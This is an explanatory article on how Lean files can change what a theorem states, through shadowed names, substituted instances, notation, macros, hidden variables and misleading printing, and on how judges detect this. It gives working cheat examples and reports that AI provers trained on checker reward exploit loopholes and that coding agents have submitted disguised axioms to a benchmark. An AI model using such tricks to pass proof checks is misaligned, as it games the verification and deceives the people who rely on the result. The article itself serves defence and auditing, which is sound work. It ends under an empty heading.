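# Redefinitions, Notation and Macros That Change What a Formal Theorem States, and How Proof Checkers Catch Them

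## What a proof checker certifies and how a statement gets its meaning

A proof assistant is a program in which people write mathematical definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language. It checks that each proof follows from the rules of a fixed logic. Well-known examples are Lean, Isabelle, HOL and Rocq (formerly Coq). Mathematicians use proof assistants to confirm arguments too long or intricate for a referee to check, and engineers use them to show that hardware or software meets its specification. Developers of language models also use them, mostly Lean 4 with its community library Mathlib, to check a model's proofs without a human having to read them.

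That verdict is credible because a small program, the kernel, checks every proof. Users rarely write out a formal proof in full. Instead they write tactics, short commands such as "simplify" or "do induction on n", and each tactic runs a program that searches for a proof and may well contain bugs. The program has to produce a proof term, an object that spells out every inference, and the kernel checks that term against the statement. This principle is called the de Bruijn criterion. Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, quotes Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk, who explain that the proof may fill several megabytes but the verifying program can stay small, and that anyone who doubts the result can run their own checker.

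The origin of a proof therefore does not matter. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to writing a checker, treats tactics as untrusted code, and a language model is in the same position as a tactic. By June 2026, the starter problem on a public evaluation site for provers, *2 + 2 = 4* in Lean, had nineteen listed solutions from Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.6 and others, and checking them did not require knowing how these systems had reasoned.

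### From text to kernel term

With a short proof added, the starter problem reads:

```
theorem two_plus_two_eq_four : (2 : Nat) + 2 = 4 := by rfl
```

`Nat` is Lean's type of natural numbers. The formal statement, the proposition that the theorem asserts, is between the first lone colon and `:=`. The proof comes after `:=`, and here it is a tactic that closes an equation when both sides compute to the same value.

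According to the Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation*, Lean parses such a line, expands its macros, elaborates it and checks the result in the kernel. Lean processes one command at a time, and each command can change the state in which Lean reads the next. That state includes the current grammar and the environment, which contains all the definitions, theorems, axioms and instances known at that point. Anything earlier in the file, or anywhere in the imported files, can therefore affect how Lean interprets the theorem.

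Parsing turns the characters into a syntax tree for an equation with a sum on its left and a numeral on its right. Any command may add a grammar rule, which takes effect from the next command. When two rules fit the same characters, Lean chooses the longer match, then the one with higher priority. If they are still tied, it tries each reading and reports an error unless exactly one makes sense. The Lean Language Reference's *Custom Operators* gives an example with `+`, the symbol in our theorem, in which one line declares it to mean "or" between propositions. At normal priority, `2 + 2` is still a number because the other reading fails. At high priority, Lean no longer considers ordinary addition, and `2 + 2` produces an error.

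Lean next expands macros, which are rules that rewrite source syntax into other syntax. The standard `+` and `=` are macros that lead to the functions `HAdd.hAdd` and `Eq`. Lean rewrites the outermost layer until no macro remains there, then works inward, expanding macros as it meets them. A file can add its own rules to the table that holds the standard macros, so it can replace one statement with another before Lean has given any part of the original a type.

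Elaboration produces the fully explicit term. According to the notes in Lean's source code, which LeanSearch reproduces, `2 + 2` is syntax, and elaboration turns it into an expression. To do this, Lean must determine which definition the name `Nat` refers to, what type each numeral has, and which operation `+` denotes. Replying to Pocock (2023) in *Eq.refl synthesised terms*, the contributor Kyle Miller explained that for `2 + 3 = 5`, Lean infers that the numerals are natural numbers and that `+` is natural-number addition, and fills in the arguments that the text leaves out.

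Lean determines what `+` means by looking for an instance, a registered rule that ties the symbol to an operation for a given type. Files can register instances too. In *Instance override phenomenon*, Jäckle (2025) registered a high-priority instance that makes `+` on natural numbers mean subtraction, and Lean then evaluated `2 + 3` to 0. With that instance in force, our theorem `2 + 2 = 4` would look the same but mean that 2 − 2 is 4, which is false, and `2 + 2 = 0` would be provable.

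Such interference also happens by accident. In *Can't express 2 + 2 + 4?*, Marvin (2026), a newcomer to Lean, could not get the proposition `2 + 2 = 4` to compile. Lean required the numeral 2 to be a function between two types that Marvin had defined in a different file and had not mentioned in that line. The same line worked in a fresh file. Lean reported an error because the types did not fit, but it gives no error message for a redefinition whose types do.

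With nothing unusual in the environment, the statement reaches the kernel in roughly this form:

```
@Eq Nat
  (@HAdd.hAdd Nat Nat Nat (@instHAdd Nat instAddNat)
    (@OfNat.ofNat Nat 2 (instOfNatNat 2))
    (@OfNat.ofNat Nat 2 (instOfNatNat 2)))
  (@OfNat.ofNat Nat 4 (instOfNatNat 4))
```

The `@` signs mean that all arguments are written explicitly. `instAddNat` is the standard instance for addition, and Jäckle's trick would replace it with another constant. The proof term is `Eq.refl`, which proves that a thing equals itself, so the kernel must check that `2 + 2` and `4` are equal by definition. It could do this by unfolding addition, which Lean defines by recursion on the second number: 2 + 2 is the successor of 2 + 1, which is the successor of 2 + 0, which is 2. In practice, the kernel computes 4 directly using fast built-in arithmetic for natural numbers.

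No notation, macros or instance search remain at this point, but the kernel still depends on the environment for the definitions that the names refer to. It checks that each definition follows the rules of the type theory, and a function that subtracts follows them just as one that adds does.

### What the check leaves open

A person judging a submission (a file or project offered as a proof) reads the text, while the kernel checks the term. Lean's editor marks a finished theorem with two blue ticks. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, the ticks mean that Lean has elaborated the statement using the syntax and instances defined in the file and its imports, and that the kernel has accepted a proof of the elaborated statement. A reader who gives every symbol its usual meaning is assuming that the file has not changed those meanings.

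The manual therefore separates whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means. This distinction goes back at least to Pollack's *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* (1997). Pollack imagines giving someone a set of files said to contain a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. "Is it a theorem?" is a formal question about whether the files contain a correct derivation in the stated logic. A machine can answer it, and a doubter can repeat the check with a simple program of their own. "What theorem is it?" is an informal question that no machine can answer, because it requires comparing the formal statement with a mathematician's understanding of Fermat's claim.

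By Pollack's argument, someone who trusts the checker can also skip all the lemmas and read only the assumptions, the formal statement, and the definitions it depends on, directly or through other definitions. For `2 + 2 = 4`, those definitions are equality, the natural numbers, addition and a few instances. For the Riemann hypothesis, they include the zeta function, the complex numbers and many definitions from analysis.

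Pollack noticed that people read a string of characters while the checker works on an abstract tree. He held that a reader who does not understand how the two correspond has no reason to believe the verdict, however reliable the checker. A system with user-extensible syntax should therefore also have a plain official syntax that is easy to parse and print. Lean's source language does not meet this requirement, because any file can extend its grammar. *Type Checking in Lean 4* warns that a minimal checker offers no protection against declarations that are logically sound but "designed to fool a human operator", and that the popularity of custom syntax among Lean users makes such protection harder to build.

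### Invalid proofs, mistranslations and changed statements

Three quite different things can be wrong with a theorem that has passed the check.

In rare cases, the system accepts an invalid proof, which does not establish the formal statement. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) records that in July 2026 Patrick Hulin, with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, discovered a kernel bug that let a malicious program running in the same process get any theorem accepted. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), from August, lists fixes for several more kernel bugs. Two of these affected even users of Comparator, the Lean project's tool for judging untrusted proofs, unless they ran an independently written kernel alongside the official one. In failures of this kind, the statement may mean exactly what it seems to mean, and the remedy is more and better checkers.

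A proof can also be valid when someone has mistranslated the problem in good faith. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audited five widely used sets of Lean problems and their variants, about 10,000 problems in all. Its automatic checkers reported 4,833 findings, 398 of them with a machine-checkable certificate that a statement was, for example, false or vacuous. The variants overlap, so these numbers are not error rates. Typical mistakes are simple ones. Subtraction on Lean's natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 is 0, and a translator who forgets this writes down a different problem. Another translator formalised an inequality but left out the second half of the exercise, which was to determine when equality holds. A prover that solves such a problem has made no mistake, and only someone who compares the Lean statement with the original will notice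 the error.

With a changed statement, the submission introduces the fault. The problem setter had a correct statement in mind, or even on file, but the submitted file makes the same words mean something else. Baliuka (2023) described this situation in *Cheating detection in Lean?* on the Lean community's forum. Someone claims a prize for the Riemann hypothesis and submits a file of perhaps millions of lines, plus a very short one that imports Mathlib and the big file and states the theorem as `RiemannHypothesis`. Baliuka's list of ways to cheat included redefining `RiemannHypothesis` and using many kinds of macros. Either would leave the short file looking flawless. One reply pointed to Pollack's paper.

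Deciding whether `RiemannHypothesis` captures Riemann's conjecture, which is Pollack's informal question, takes human judgement. It is easier to check whether the submission has proved Mathlib's `RiemannHypothesis` or some other proposition under that name. A program can do this by comparing the two formal statements, if the judge has compiled a trusted copy separately. Comparator works this way.

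### Honest and malicious submissions

How much checking a proof needs depends on where it comes from. Lean's developers call a proof attempt honest when its goal is a valid proof. An honest attempt may contain mistakes, including bugs in tactics and other code that runs during compilation, but no code whose only evident purpose is to get around the system. Malicious code is designed to mislead the user, exploit bugs or compromise the machine. The Lean Language Reference classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious, and its sequence of checks becomes stricter to guard against malicious code.

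The label is best taken as a rule about precautions, since nobody can tell from a model's good record on easy problems what its next file contains. Developers also often reward a prover whenever the checker accepts its output, so training reinforces whatever gets accepted, including proofs that exploit loopholes. Ammanamanchi and colleagues predict that provers trained in this way will find and exploit any loophole that raises the reward.

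### Axioms

It is possible to cheat without changing the statement, by adding an axiom. In Lean, an axiom is a constant declared with a type but no definition. If the type is a proposition, the constant counts as a proof of it. Lean cannot check whether a new axiom is true or consistent with the others. The example in Lean's *Axioms* assumes `False` and derives 2 = 5 in one line. However, the command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem relies on, including those that come from other theorems it uses.

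Three axioms are part of ordinary mathematics in Lean:

- `propext`: if two propositions imply each other, they are equal.
- `Quot.sound`: if a relation holds between two elements, they become equal in the quotient by that relation.
- `Classical.choice`: from a proof that a type is not empty, one obtains an element of it. Lean's proof that every proposition is either true or false rests on this axiom.

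A constructive mathematician may object to `Classical.choice`, since it yields an element with no method for computing it, but most mathematicians use all three axioms without noticing. These three are usually the only axioms a judge permits. Small computations need none of them, and Colboubrani (2025) gives `1 + 1 = 2` as an example. The name `sorryAx` in the output means that the proof is unfinished, and a name containing `_native` means that the compiler, not the kernel, carried out a computation. It is better to compare the names with a program than by eye. In the thread that Baliuka started, Jason Yuen proved 2 + 2 = 5 from an axiom whose name looks like `propext` but has a Greek omicron in place of the o.

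A clean list of axioms is no evidence of what the statement means. Jäckle's subtraction instance is a definition, and the list does not include definitions. Under that instance, a proof of `2 + 2 = 0` by computation would depend on no axioms.

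## Redefined names, substituted operations and hidden hypotheses

Niels Voss, replying to Rute (2025) in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, pointed out that Lean does not separate the statements a judge has to trust from the untrusted proof code around them, which can alter a later statement. Namespaces, instances and shared variables are enough to do this, and honest files use all of them.

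### Shadowed names

Shadowing means introducing a new definition under a name that readers associate with a standard one. Xin, Schneidman and colleagues (2026), in *AXLE*, their paper on a cloud service for checking and editing Lean proofs, give a short example:

```
namespace hack
def sqrt (r : ℝ) := r
end hack

section
open hack
theorem impossible : sqrt 4 = 4 := by rfl
end
```

Here `ℝ` is the type of real numbers, and the new `sqrt` returns its argument unchanged. The definition is inside the namespace `hack`, so its full name is `hack.sqrt`, and `open hack` lets later code refer to it as `sqrt`. Mathlib's square root is named `Real.sqrt`, so the two definitions can coexist.

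According to the Lean Language Reference's *Identifiers*, Lean resolves a short name to a full one by searching local variables first, then variables declared for the whole section, then the current namespace and those around it, and finally the namespaces that the file has opened. In the example, only the opened namespace contains a match, so `sqrt` means `hack.sqrt`.

If the file had also opened `Real`, Lean would have found two candidates of equal rank. It would have reported an error, as with tied grammar rules, because both functions take a real number and return one. But if the theorem were inside the `hack` namespace, Lean would report no error. The current namespace outranks opened ones, so `sqrt` would mean `hack.sqrt` even with `open Real` on the line above.

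A theorem can be in a namespace without a `namespace` line near it. As the Lean Language Reference's *Namespaces and Sections* explains, a dot in a declaration's name also sets the namespace, so a theorem called `hack.impossible` has `hack` as its current namespace.

Lean rejects a second definition with the same full name as an existing one, so a submission that imports Mathlib cannot overwrite `RiemannHypothesis`, the name in Baliuka's scenario. But it can define `hack.RiemannHypothesis` and state its theorem inside the `hack` namespace, where `RiemannHypothesis` refers to the new definition. An author can write `_root_.RiemannHypothesis`, which Lean looks up from the top level, to refer to Mathlib's version from any namespace.

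The proof of `sqrt 4 = 4` is valid because `sqrt` here means `hack.sqrt`, which is the identity function. The tactic `rfl` unfolds `hack.sqrt 4` to 4, and the kernel confirms that 4 equals 4. Lean reports no error, and the axiom list contains nothing beyond the usual three. The same text would be false under Mathlib's definition, because the square root of 4 is 2.

The full name reveals the substitution. After the section ends, Lean prints the statement as `hack.sqrt 4 = 4`, and Xin and colleagues' checker shows the same name when it rejects the file. While `hack` is still open, Lean also shortens names in its output, so the printed statement looks as ordinary as the source.

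### Substituted instances

Fermat's Last Theorem states that when n is greater than 2, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. Lee (2025), in *Cheating at proofs using multiple instances*, "proved" it in a few lines, which amount to this:

```
instance : Pow Nat Nat where
  pow _ _ := 1

@[simp]
theorem every_power_is_one (m k : Nat) : m ^ k = 1 := rfl

theorem fermat (a b c n : Nat) (h : 2 < n ∧ 0 < a ∧ 0 < b) :
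    ¬ (a ^ n + b ^ n = c ^ n) := by
  simp
```

The first command registers an instance under which every power of a natural number is 1. The lemma states this and makes it available to `simp`, Lean's simplification tactic, which then turns the goal into 1 + 1 ≠ 1 and proves it.

To give `a ^ n` a meaning, Lean searches for an instance of the class `Pow` for two natural numbers. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Instance Synthesis*, Lean tries the registered candidates in order of priority, and among candidates of equal priority it tries the most recent first. It stops at the first candidate that works. Jäckle gave the subtraction instance a high priority, but Lee's instance has the default priority, and Lean chooses it only because it came last.

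Stopping early is reasonable only if the remaining candidates would have given the same operation. The manual describes this as assuming that instances are "morally canonical". Library authors take care to respect this assumption, but Lean does not enforce it, and Lee's instance violates it.

The standard power function is still in the environment. Theorems that Lean compiled earlier keep their meaning because elaboration writes the chosen instance into each statement. Two identical lines in one file can therefore state different things if someone registers an instance between them.

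Lee's proof never uses the hypothesis that n is greater than 2. Any correct proof must use it, because the theorem fails for n = 2, where 3² + 4² = 5². The omission is therefore a reason for suspicion, but a proof that mentions the hypothesis could still be fake, since a more careful cheat could include it somewhere.

Lee remarks that in a long file the instance could be far from the theorem and much harder to notice. *Theorem Proving in Lean 4* explains that imports are transitive, so the instance could also be in a file that the submission imports only indirectly. An author can attach an instance to a namespace so that it takes effect only when someone opens that namespace. A line such as `open scoped Demo` may then be the only thing near the theorem that affects what its symbols mean.

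Lee could imagine doing something like this by accident, and under the manual's rules it might happen as follows. Suppose an author introduces `Cost` as an abbreviation for `Nat` and registers an instance that makes `+` on costs mean "the larger of the two". Lean unfolds abbreviations when it searches for instances, so `+` now has that meaning on all natural numbers. If the author had used an ordinary definition for `Cost`, Lean would have treated the two as separate types in that search.

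#### Function names and numerals

Lee also wrote a version of the theorem that this trick does not affect. It replaces the symbols with function names, using `Nat.pow a n` for `a ^ n`, `Nat.add` for `+` and `Nat.lt` for `<`. `Nat.pow` names one particular function, so Lean does not search for an instance.

Statements in this style are tedious to read, and they are not completely safe. A file can define `hack.Nat.pow` and state the theorem inside `hack`, which is shadowing again. Lee's second version also still contains the numerals 0 and 2, and their meaning depends on instances too. Matt Diamond demonstrated this in a reply:

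```
instance : OfNat Nat 0 where
  ofNat := 1

example : (1 : Nat) = 0 := rfl
```

Lean uses the `OfNat` class to determine which element of a type a numeral denotes. With this instance active, the numeral 0 denotes the number one, so the last line states that one equals one.

A theorem that reads `1 = 0` is obviously suspect, but the same instance could mislead readers in a serious statement. With `0` denoting one, the hypothesis `0 < a` would require a to be greater than one, and `n ≠ 0` would exclude one instead of zero. If someone made the numeral 2 denote five, Lee's version with function names would cover only exponents above five.

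### Hypotheses declared before the theorem

A submission can also leave every name and symbol alone and add an assumption. An author who proves many theorems about the same objects can declare them once, with the command `variable`, and Lean adds them to the theorems that need them. Hypotheses can enter in the same way. When Rute described how an AI might exploit Lean's quirks to make a proof look believable, "some inconsistent variables put before the theorem" was the simple example. Rute thought such exploits rare at the time, December 2025. A minimal case might look like this:

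```
variable (n : Nat) (h : n < 0)
include h

theorem target : 2 + 2 = 5 := absurd h (Nat.not_lt_zero n)
```

The hypothesis `h` is that the natural number n is less than zero. The command `include h` adds it to the theorems that follow, so the full statement of `target` is that for every natural number n, if n < 0, then 2 + 2 = 5. This is true because no natural number is less than zero, and the proof simply derives a contradiction from `h`.

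Lean reports no error because implications with impossible premises are ordinary mathematics. Every proof by contradiction derives something from assumptions that cannot all hold. The axiom list does not include `h` because `h` is part of the statement. It would if the author had declared the same assumption with the command `axiom`.

Lean adds a variable to only some of the theorems below it. According to the Lean Language Reference, Lean includes a variable if the theorem's header mentions it or an `include` command lists it. Lean also includes a variable in square brackets, which marks an instance for Lean to find by itself, if everything it depends on is already included. A judge who searches only for `include` will miss this last case. Mathlib's `Fact` class wraps a proposition so that instance search can find it. The line `variable [Fact (1 = 2)]` depends on no other variable, so it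 adds a false assumption to every theorem in its scope.

Older versions of Lean also added a variable to a theorem when only its proof used it, so editing the proof could change what the theorem stated. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.11.0* (2024) records that this behaviour ended in September 2024 and gives that as the reason for the change. Under the current rule, edits to the proof can no longer change the statement, but lines above the theorem still can.

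Lean warns about an included variable that a proof never uses and suggests excluding it. This catches harmless extra hypotheses, but Lean gives no such warning about a contradictory hypothesis that the whole proof depends on, because the proof uses it.

The command `#check target` shows the added hypothesis because it prints all the theorem's parameters, including `(h : n < 0)`. A contradiction between hypotheses is harder to recognise. An honest author may declare two conditions hundreds of lines apart that each look sensible but cannot both hold. Finding an example that satisfies all the hypotheses at once rules this out.

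### Unknown names that become variables

Lean may also treat an undeclared name in a theorem's header as an implicit parameter, a variable whose value Lean infers when someone applies the theorem. This saves mathematicians from declaring every variable, but it can also turn a misspelled name into a new variable.

The Lean Language Reference's *Headers and Signatures* gives the conditions under which Lean adds an undeclared name as a variable. Lean must be able to infer the variable's type from the rest of the header, and the name must not be applied to arguments as a function. The option `autoImplicit` controls this feature, and `relaxedAutoImplicit` extends it from names such as `n` or `x1` to whole words. Both are on by default, according to the Lean 4.28 manual. In the manual's example, an author misspells the type `Answer` as `Asnwer`, and Lean adds a type variable called `Asnwer`. The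 author gets an error only because a later line doesn't fit the new type, and the message does not mention the misspelling.

Mathlib turns `autoImplicit` off for its own files, but a separate project that imports Mathlib does not inherit that setting, and a file can turn the option back on. A judge can put `set_option autoImplicit false` directly before the theorem so that Lean reports unknown names as errors.

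*ASSESS* (2025), a paper on measuring how similar two formal statements are, describes a language model that made this mistake while formalising a problem about the polynomial X⁴ + 4X³ + 6X² + 2X + 1. The model wrote `wilsons_poly` in place of the polynomial and never defined it. Lean turned the name into a variable, so the statement became a claim about an arbitrary polynomial. The statement still passed an automatic check for equivalence with the reference statement, because the check allowed Lean to fill in the variable and Lean filled in the right polynomial.

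The slip made that statement stronger, since a claim about every polynomial includes the one in the problem. Replacing a constant with a variable usually has this effect. A proof of the general statement would still settle the original problem, as long as Lean infers the type that the constant was meant to have. With a different type, the symbols around the variable may denote other operations, so the proof might not settle the original problem. A more common problem is that the general claim is false, so a prover can spend its time on a statement that has no proof.

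### Inspecting a statement by hand

All of these changes are visible in the compiled statement, and Lean has commands for finding them. When a theorem's meaning is in doubt, the Lean Language Reference recommends carefully checking the statement and every definition it refers to, with particular attention to notation and type classes (the families to which instances belong).

The simplest tool is the editor's "Go to Definition" command, applied to each name in the statement. It should lead to Lean's own library or to Mathlib. If it leads to a definition in the submission, as it does for `hack.sqrt`, the judge has to read that definition and everything it relies on. Checking symbols takes more care, because even Lee's file uses the standard class for `^` and changes only the instance. The Lean Focused Research Organization (2025), which develops Lean, announced in September that the command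 also supports instances in version 4.23.

`#check` followed by the theorem's name prints the full statement, including the parameters that came from `variable` commands and those Lean created from unknown names. A dagger after a parameter's name means that Lean also invented the name. Since version 4.18, according to the Lean Language Reference, the editor has also displayed automatically created variables next to the source text, with their types shown on hover.

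Two options make the printed statement more informative:

- `set_option pp.fullNames true` makes Lean print names in full, so that `hack.sqrt` does not shrink to `sqrt`.
- `set_option pp.explicit true` makes Lean print all arguments, including the instance behind each symbol.

The second option produces output like the previous section's example, where `2 + 2 = 4` filled five lines. For a research-level theorem, the output can be very long. Its instance names can also be misleading, because Lean names an unnamed instance after its class and type, so a substitute may have nearly the same name as the original. Checking where each instance comes from is safer.

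For checking a single symbol, the more targeted command `#synth Pow Nat Nat` works better. It prints the instance that Lean would choose for powers of natural numbers at that point in the file. The command must come directly before the theorem, and the judge should compare its output with the output in a fresh file that imports only Mathlib. Lee suggested `set_option trace.Meta.synthInstance true`, which makes Lean log its search for each instance in the theorem, but still hoped for something easier because the instance declarations can be difficult to track down.

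These methods work well for a short statement in a file by an honest author. They are less dependable against a malicious author, because the commands run inside the submitted file, which can also change how Lean prints terms.

### Sanity facts and their limit

Some people who replied to Lee proposed testing the operations instead of tracing them. Ruben Van de Velde suggested proving facts about the definition, for example that 2 ^ 2 is 4 and not 1, which would expose Lee's instance. Yakov Pechersky would have had a little more confidence in the file if it also proved that a² + b² = c² has infinitely many positive solutions. Under Lee's instance, that equation becomes 1 + 1 = 1 and has none. But Pechersky also saw that an instance could behave correctly for exponent 2 and wrongly for all others.

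General laws are harder to satisfy with a fake definition. For Fermat's Last Theorem, Kevin Buzzard proposed proving the Peano axioms, which characterise the natural numbers, together with the defining facts about addition, powers, order, the numeral 3 and the logical symbols. For powers, the defining equations are a⁰ = 1 and aⁿ⁺¹ = aⁿ · a. If zero, one, addition and multiplication have their usual meanings, these two equations determine every power by induction, so an altered instance that satisfies them must give the usual values.

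Daniel Weber correctly replied that a file could still redefine the power operation after proving Buzzard's facts. Those proofs would remain valid, but they would be about the old operation, while a later theorem would use the new one.

Sanity facts are therefore useful only if the judge adds them directly before the theorem, in the same namespace and section. Even there, they test only the symbols the judge thought of. The equation 2 ^ 2 = 4 does not involve the numeral 0, so it would not detect Diamond's instance. It also would not reveal a contradictory variable. If the proof of a sanity fact can use such a variable, the fact is worthless as a check, because even a false equation about powers follows from a contradiction.

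Van de Velde also suggested defining the conclusion outside the purported proof, as Mathlib does with `FermatLastTheorem`, so that a bad instance in the proof file cannot affect it. Johan Commelin added that the direction of the imports matters. If the file that defines the conclusion imports the purported proof, the bad instance comes with it and may change what the definition means. Either the proof file has to import the statement, or a new file has to import both.

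## Notation, macros and misleading printed output

A file can also change what a symbol means by changing Lean's grammar, and some people have good reasons to do so. Altenkirch (2025), in *shadowing prelude operations*, asked the Lean community how to redefine some standard symbols for a logic course. The attempt began with these lines:

```
local prefix:90 "!" => not
local infixl:50 " && " => and
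local infixl:40 " || " => or
```

Each line declares a notation, a rule that links a written symbol to a term. After the second line, `b && c` means the function `and` applied to `b` and `c`. The numbers determine how tightly the symbols bind, so `!b && c` means `(!b) && c`. `infixl` makes repeated uses group from the left. `local` restricts the notation to the current section or file. Without it, the notation would also be active in every file that imports this one.

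Altenkirch then tried to state De Morgan's law that `!(b && c)` equals `!b || !c`, and Lean reported an ambiguous term. The standard rules for these symbols were still in the grammar at the same priority, and both readings made sense. Floris van Doorn's solution was to raise the priority in each line, for example:

```
local infixl:50 (priority := high) " && " => and
```

Lean now uses the course's definition and never tries the standard one. This removes the error, which was the only sign that `&&` has two definitions in this file. This is harmless in a classroom, since the teacher has announced the change.

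### A weaker relation behind a familiar symbol

The same syntax can make a false-looking theorem provable:

```
section
local infix:50 (priority := high) " < " => Nat.le

theorem squeezed (n : Nat) : ∃ m, n < m ∧ m < n + 1 :=
  ⟨n, Nat.le.refl, Nat.le.step Nat.le.refl⟩
end
```

On the page, the theorem appears to state that some natural number lies strictly between n and n + 1. No such number exists. But `Nat.le` means "less than or equal to", so the formal statement only requires an m with n ≤ m and m ≤ n + 1, and the proof takes m to be n. The kernel accepts the proof, which uses no axioms.

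A weaker relation makes a theorem easier to prove only when it appears in the conclusion. In a hypothesis, it makes the theorem harder to prove. For example, if `<` meant `≤`, a theorem about every n with `2 < n` would also have to cover n = 2. To weaken a theorem through its hypothesis, someone would choose a stronger relation, one that fewer numbers satisfy.

Some of the checks that expose a substituted instance miss this change. `#synth LT Nat` still reports the usual instance for `<`, but the theorem no longer uses the class `LT`. Confirming that every definition in the statement comes from a trusted library does not help either, since `Nat.le` is part of Lean itself.

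A notation can change how operations are grouped without changing the operations themselves. If a file redeclares `-` so that repeated subtractions group from the right, `5 - 3 - 1` means 5 − (3 − 1), which is 3 instead of 1. Adams's *Proof Auditing Formalised Mathematics* (2016) lists such unconventional settings among the reasons to doubt a formal proof, because a reader who assumes the usual grouping will misread the formula.

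Lean uses most notations both to read source and to print output. It can derive a printing rule from the declaration of `<` above because the right-hand side is a named function applied to two arguments. Inside the section, `#check squeezed` therefore prints `n < m`, as in the source. After `end`, the local notation is no longer active, and Lean prints the function `Nat.le` instead, usually in the shorthand `n.le m`. The option `set_option pp.notation false` has the same effect inside the section. Xin and colleagues' service AXLE also has a tool, `normalize`, that rewrites a file with full names and unfolded notation.

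Isabelle's *Theory Inner_Syntax* explains that authors can attach notation to a constant when they declare it or later with a separate command. So in Isabelle too, readers cannot tell from the original declaration alone which symbols stand for the constant further down.

### Macros and custom elaborators

A macro that turned `a < b` into `a ≤ b` would change the theorem in the same way as the notation above, but it would be easier to detect. Lean does not reverse macro expansion when it prints, so `#check` would show `≤` unless the author had also written a printing rule.

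Macros can also rewrite entire commands. Lean parses a `theorem` command as ordinary syntax, so a macro can add a hypothesis or replace the conclusion before elaboration starts.

Custom elaborators go further, because they are programs that run during compilation and decide what term or declaration a piece of syntax produces. They can inspect the environment and the type that Lean expects, so the same text may produce different results in different places. Ordinary mathematics in Lean depends on such code. Mathlib's `ring`, which proves algebraic identities, is a custom elaborator, and a reader cannot tell from the word `ring` what the program does. This hardly matters for proofs, since the kernel checks whatever the program produces, but it does matter when an elaborator helps determine what the theorem states.

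Importing a file also activates its macros and elaborators, except local ones. This caused a problem in the scenario Baliuka described, where someone offers a huge file, `EvilStuff`, as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Johan Commelin suggested importing both Mathlib and `EvilStuff` and deriving Mathlib's `RiemannHypothesis` from whatever `EvilStuff` had proved. Lean would then report an error if `EvilStuff` had reused one of Mathlib's names. Baliuka asked whether macros would still be a problem. They would, because they also apply to the judge's own lines. Eric Wieser suggested avoiding syntax altogether by having a separate Lean program load the file and extract the proof, so that the verdict would not depend on how Lean interprets any line of text.

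### An axiom under an invented name

Xin and colleagues published a short file in which a macro produces a different kind of declaration from the one that its name suggests. The file first defines a command called `totally_safe_decl` and a tactic called `fake_simp`, and then continues:

```
totally_safe_decl hello_world : False

theorem main : 1 = 2 := by exfalso; fake_simp
```

The invented command takes a name and a statement, just as an axiom declaration does. Its macro replaces the invented keyword with `axiom` and relabels the syntax tree to match, so Lean elaborates an axiom called `hello_world` that asserts `False`. In the proof, `exfalso` replaces the goal 1 = 2 with `False`, because anything follows from a falsehood. The tactic `fake_simp`, whose name suggests a relative of Lean's simplifier, is a custom elaborator that only supplies `hello_world`.

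The file compiles without error. Unlike `squeezed`, the theorem `main` states what it appears to state. Its numerals are the ordinary numbers 1 and 2, and its equals sign is ordinary equality, so comparing it with a trusted copy of the statement would show no difference. The proof is worthless, however, because it rests on a false assumption.

The axiom list reveals this because Lean computes the list from the compiled declarations, after the macro has been expanded, and there `hello_world` is an axiom whatever the source called it. AXLE's strict checker rejects `main` because this axiom "is not in the allowed set of standard axioms". For `squeezed`, however, the axiom list is clean and only a comparison of statements finds the fault, so a judge needs both checks. Xin and colleagues do not regard their example as entirely contrived, because coding agents have submitted something similar to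 a public benchmark.

### Theorems that read back as something else

A reader who distrusts the source text can ask Lean to print the compiled statement, but then has to trust the printer. Honest files can mislead here too:

```
theorem back_to_two : (2 : Int) - 3 + 3 = 2 := by decide
#check back_to_two
```

`Int` is the type of integers, and the theorem is true. By default, Lean prints it as `back_to_two : 2 - 3 + 3 = 2`, which doesn't show that the numbers are integers. If someone types that equation into a fresh file, Lean defaults to natural numbers, for which 2 − 3 is 0, so the left side is 3 and the equation is false.

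Wiedijk (2012), in *Pollack-inconsistency*, gave this problem its name, after the Pollack who asked "What theorem is it?". Let print(t) be the text that a system displays for a formal statement t, and parse(s) the statement that it reads from a text s. The requirement is that

parse(print(t)) = t

for every t. Ken K. (2017), the developer of a small proof checker called R0, puts it in words on a mailing list for users of the HOL family of provers: a Pollack-consistent system can correctly parse the formulas that it has printed itself. Not every failure does harm. If the printed text produces an error when someone reads it back in, the user at least notices. The dangerous failures are those in which a proved theorem prints as text that reads back as a false statement, because a person who sees only the output will believe something false although the kernel has made no mistake.

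Several examples come from HOL Light, a prover with an especially small kernel. According to Adams, the printer in the versions of that time never showed types. HOL Light has a type with exactly one element, so any variables x and y of that type are equal. The theorem stating this prints as `!x y. x = y`, where `!` means "for all". Without the types, it reads as if any two things are equal.

Adams also built a misleading theorem from an odd variable name. HOL Light lets a program create a variable with any string as its name, and Adams chose the string `!y. y`. It is trivial to prove that some x equals this variable, since the variable itself will do. HOL Light displays the result like this, with `?` for "there exists":

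```
|- ?x. !y. y = x
```

The symbol that looks like a quantifier is part of a variable's name, so anyone who knows the notation will misread the statement as "some number equals every number".

Definitions can cause the same trouble. Wiedijk (2011), in *Stateless HOL*, modified HOL Light so that users can undo a definition. Suppose a user defines X as 0, keeps the theorem X = 0, undoes the definition and defines X as 1. If the kernel identified constants only by name, the user could combine the old theorem with the new theorem X = 1 and derive 0 = 1. Wiedijk's kernel identifies a constant by both its name and its definition, so the two Xs are different constants and the logic stays consistent. But a printer that shows only names will still display the old theorem as `X = 0`. If a user types this in, X will refer to the new constant, and the statement will be false. Wiedijk judged HOL Light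 Pollack-inconsistent and thought a simple change to its printer would be enough to fix it.

Isabelle, Coq (now Rocq) and Mizar share this problem with HOL Light, and Adams credits Wiedijk with examples from all three. In Isabelle, as in HOL Light, the causes include irregular names and names with more than one meaning.

### HOL Zero and faithfulness

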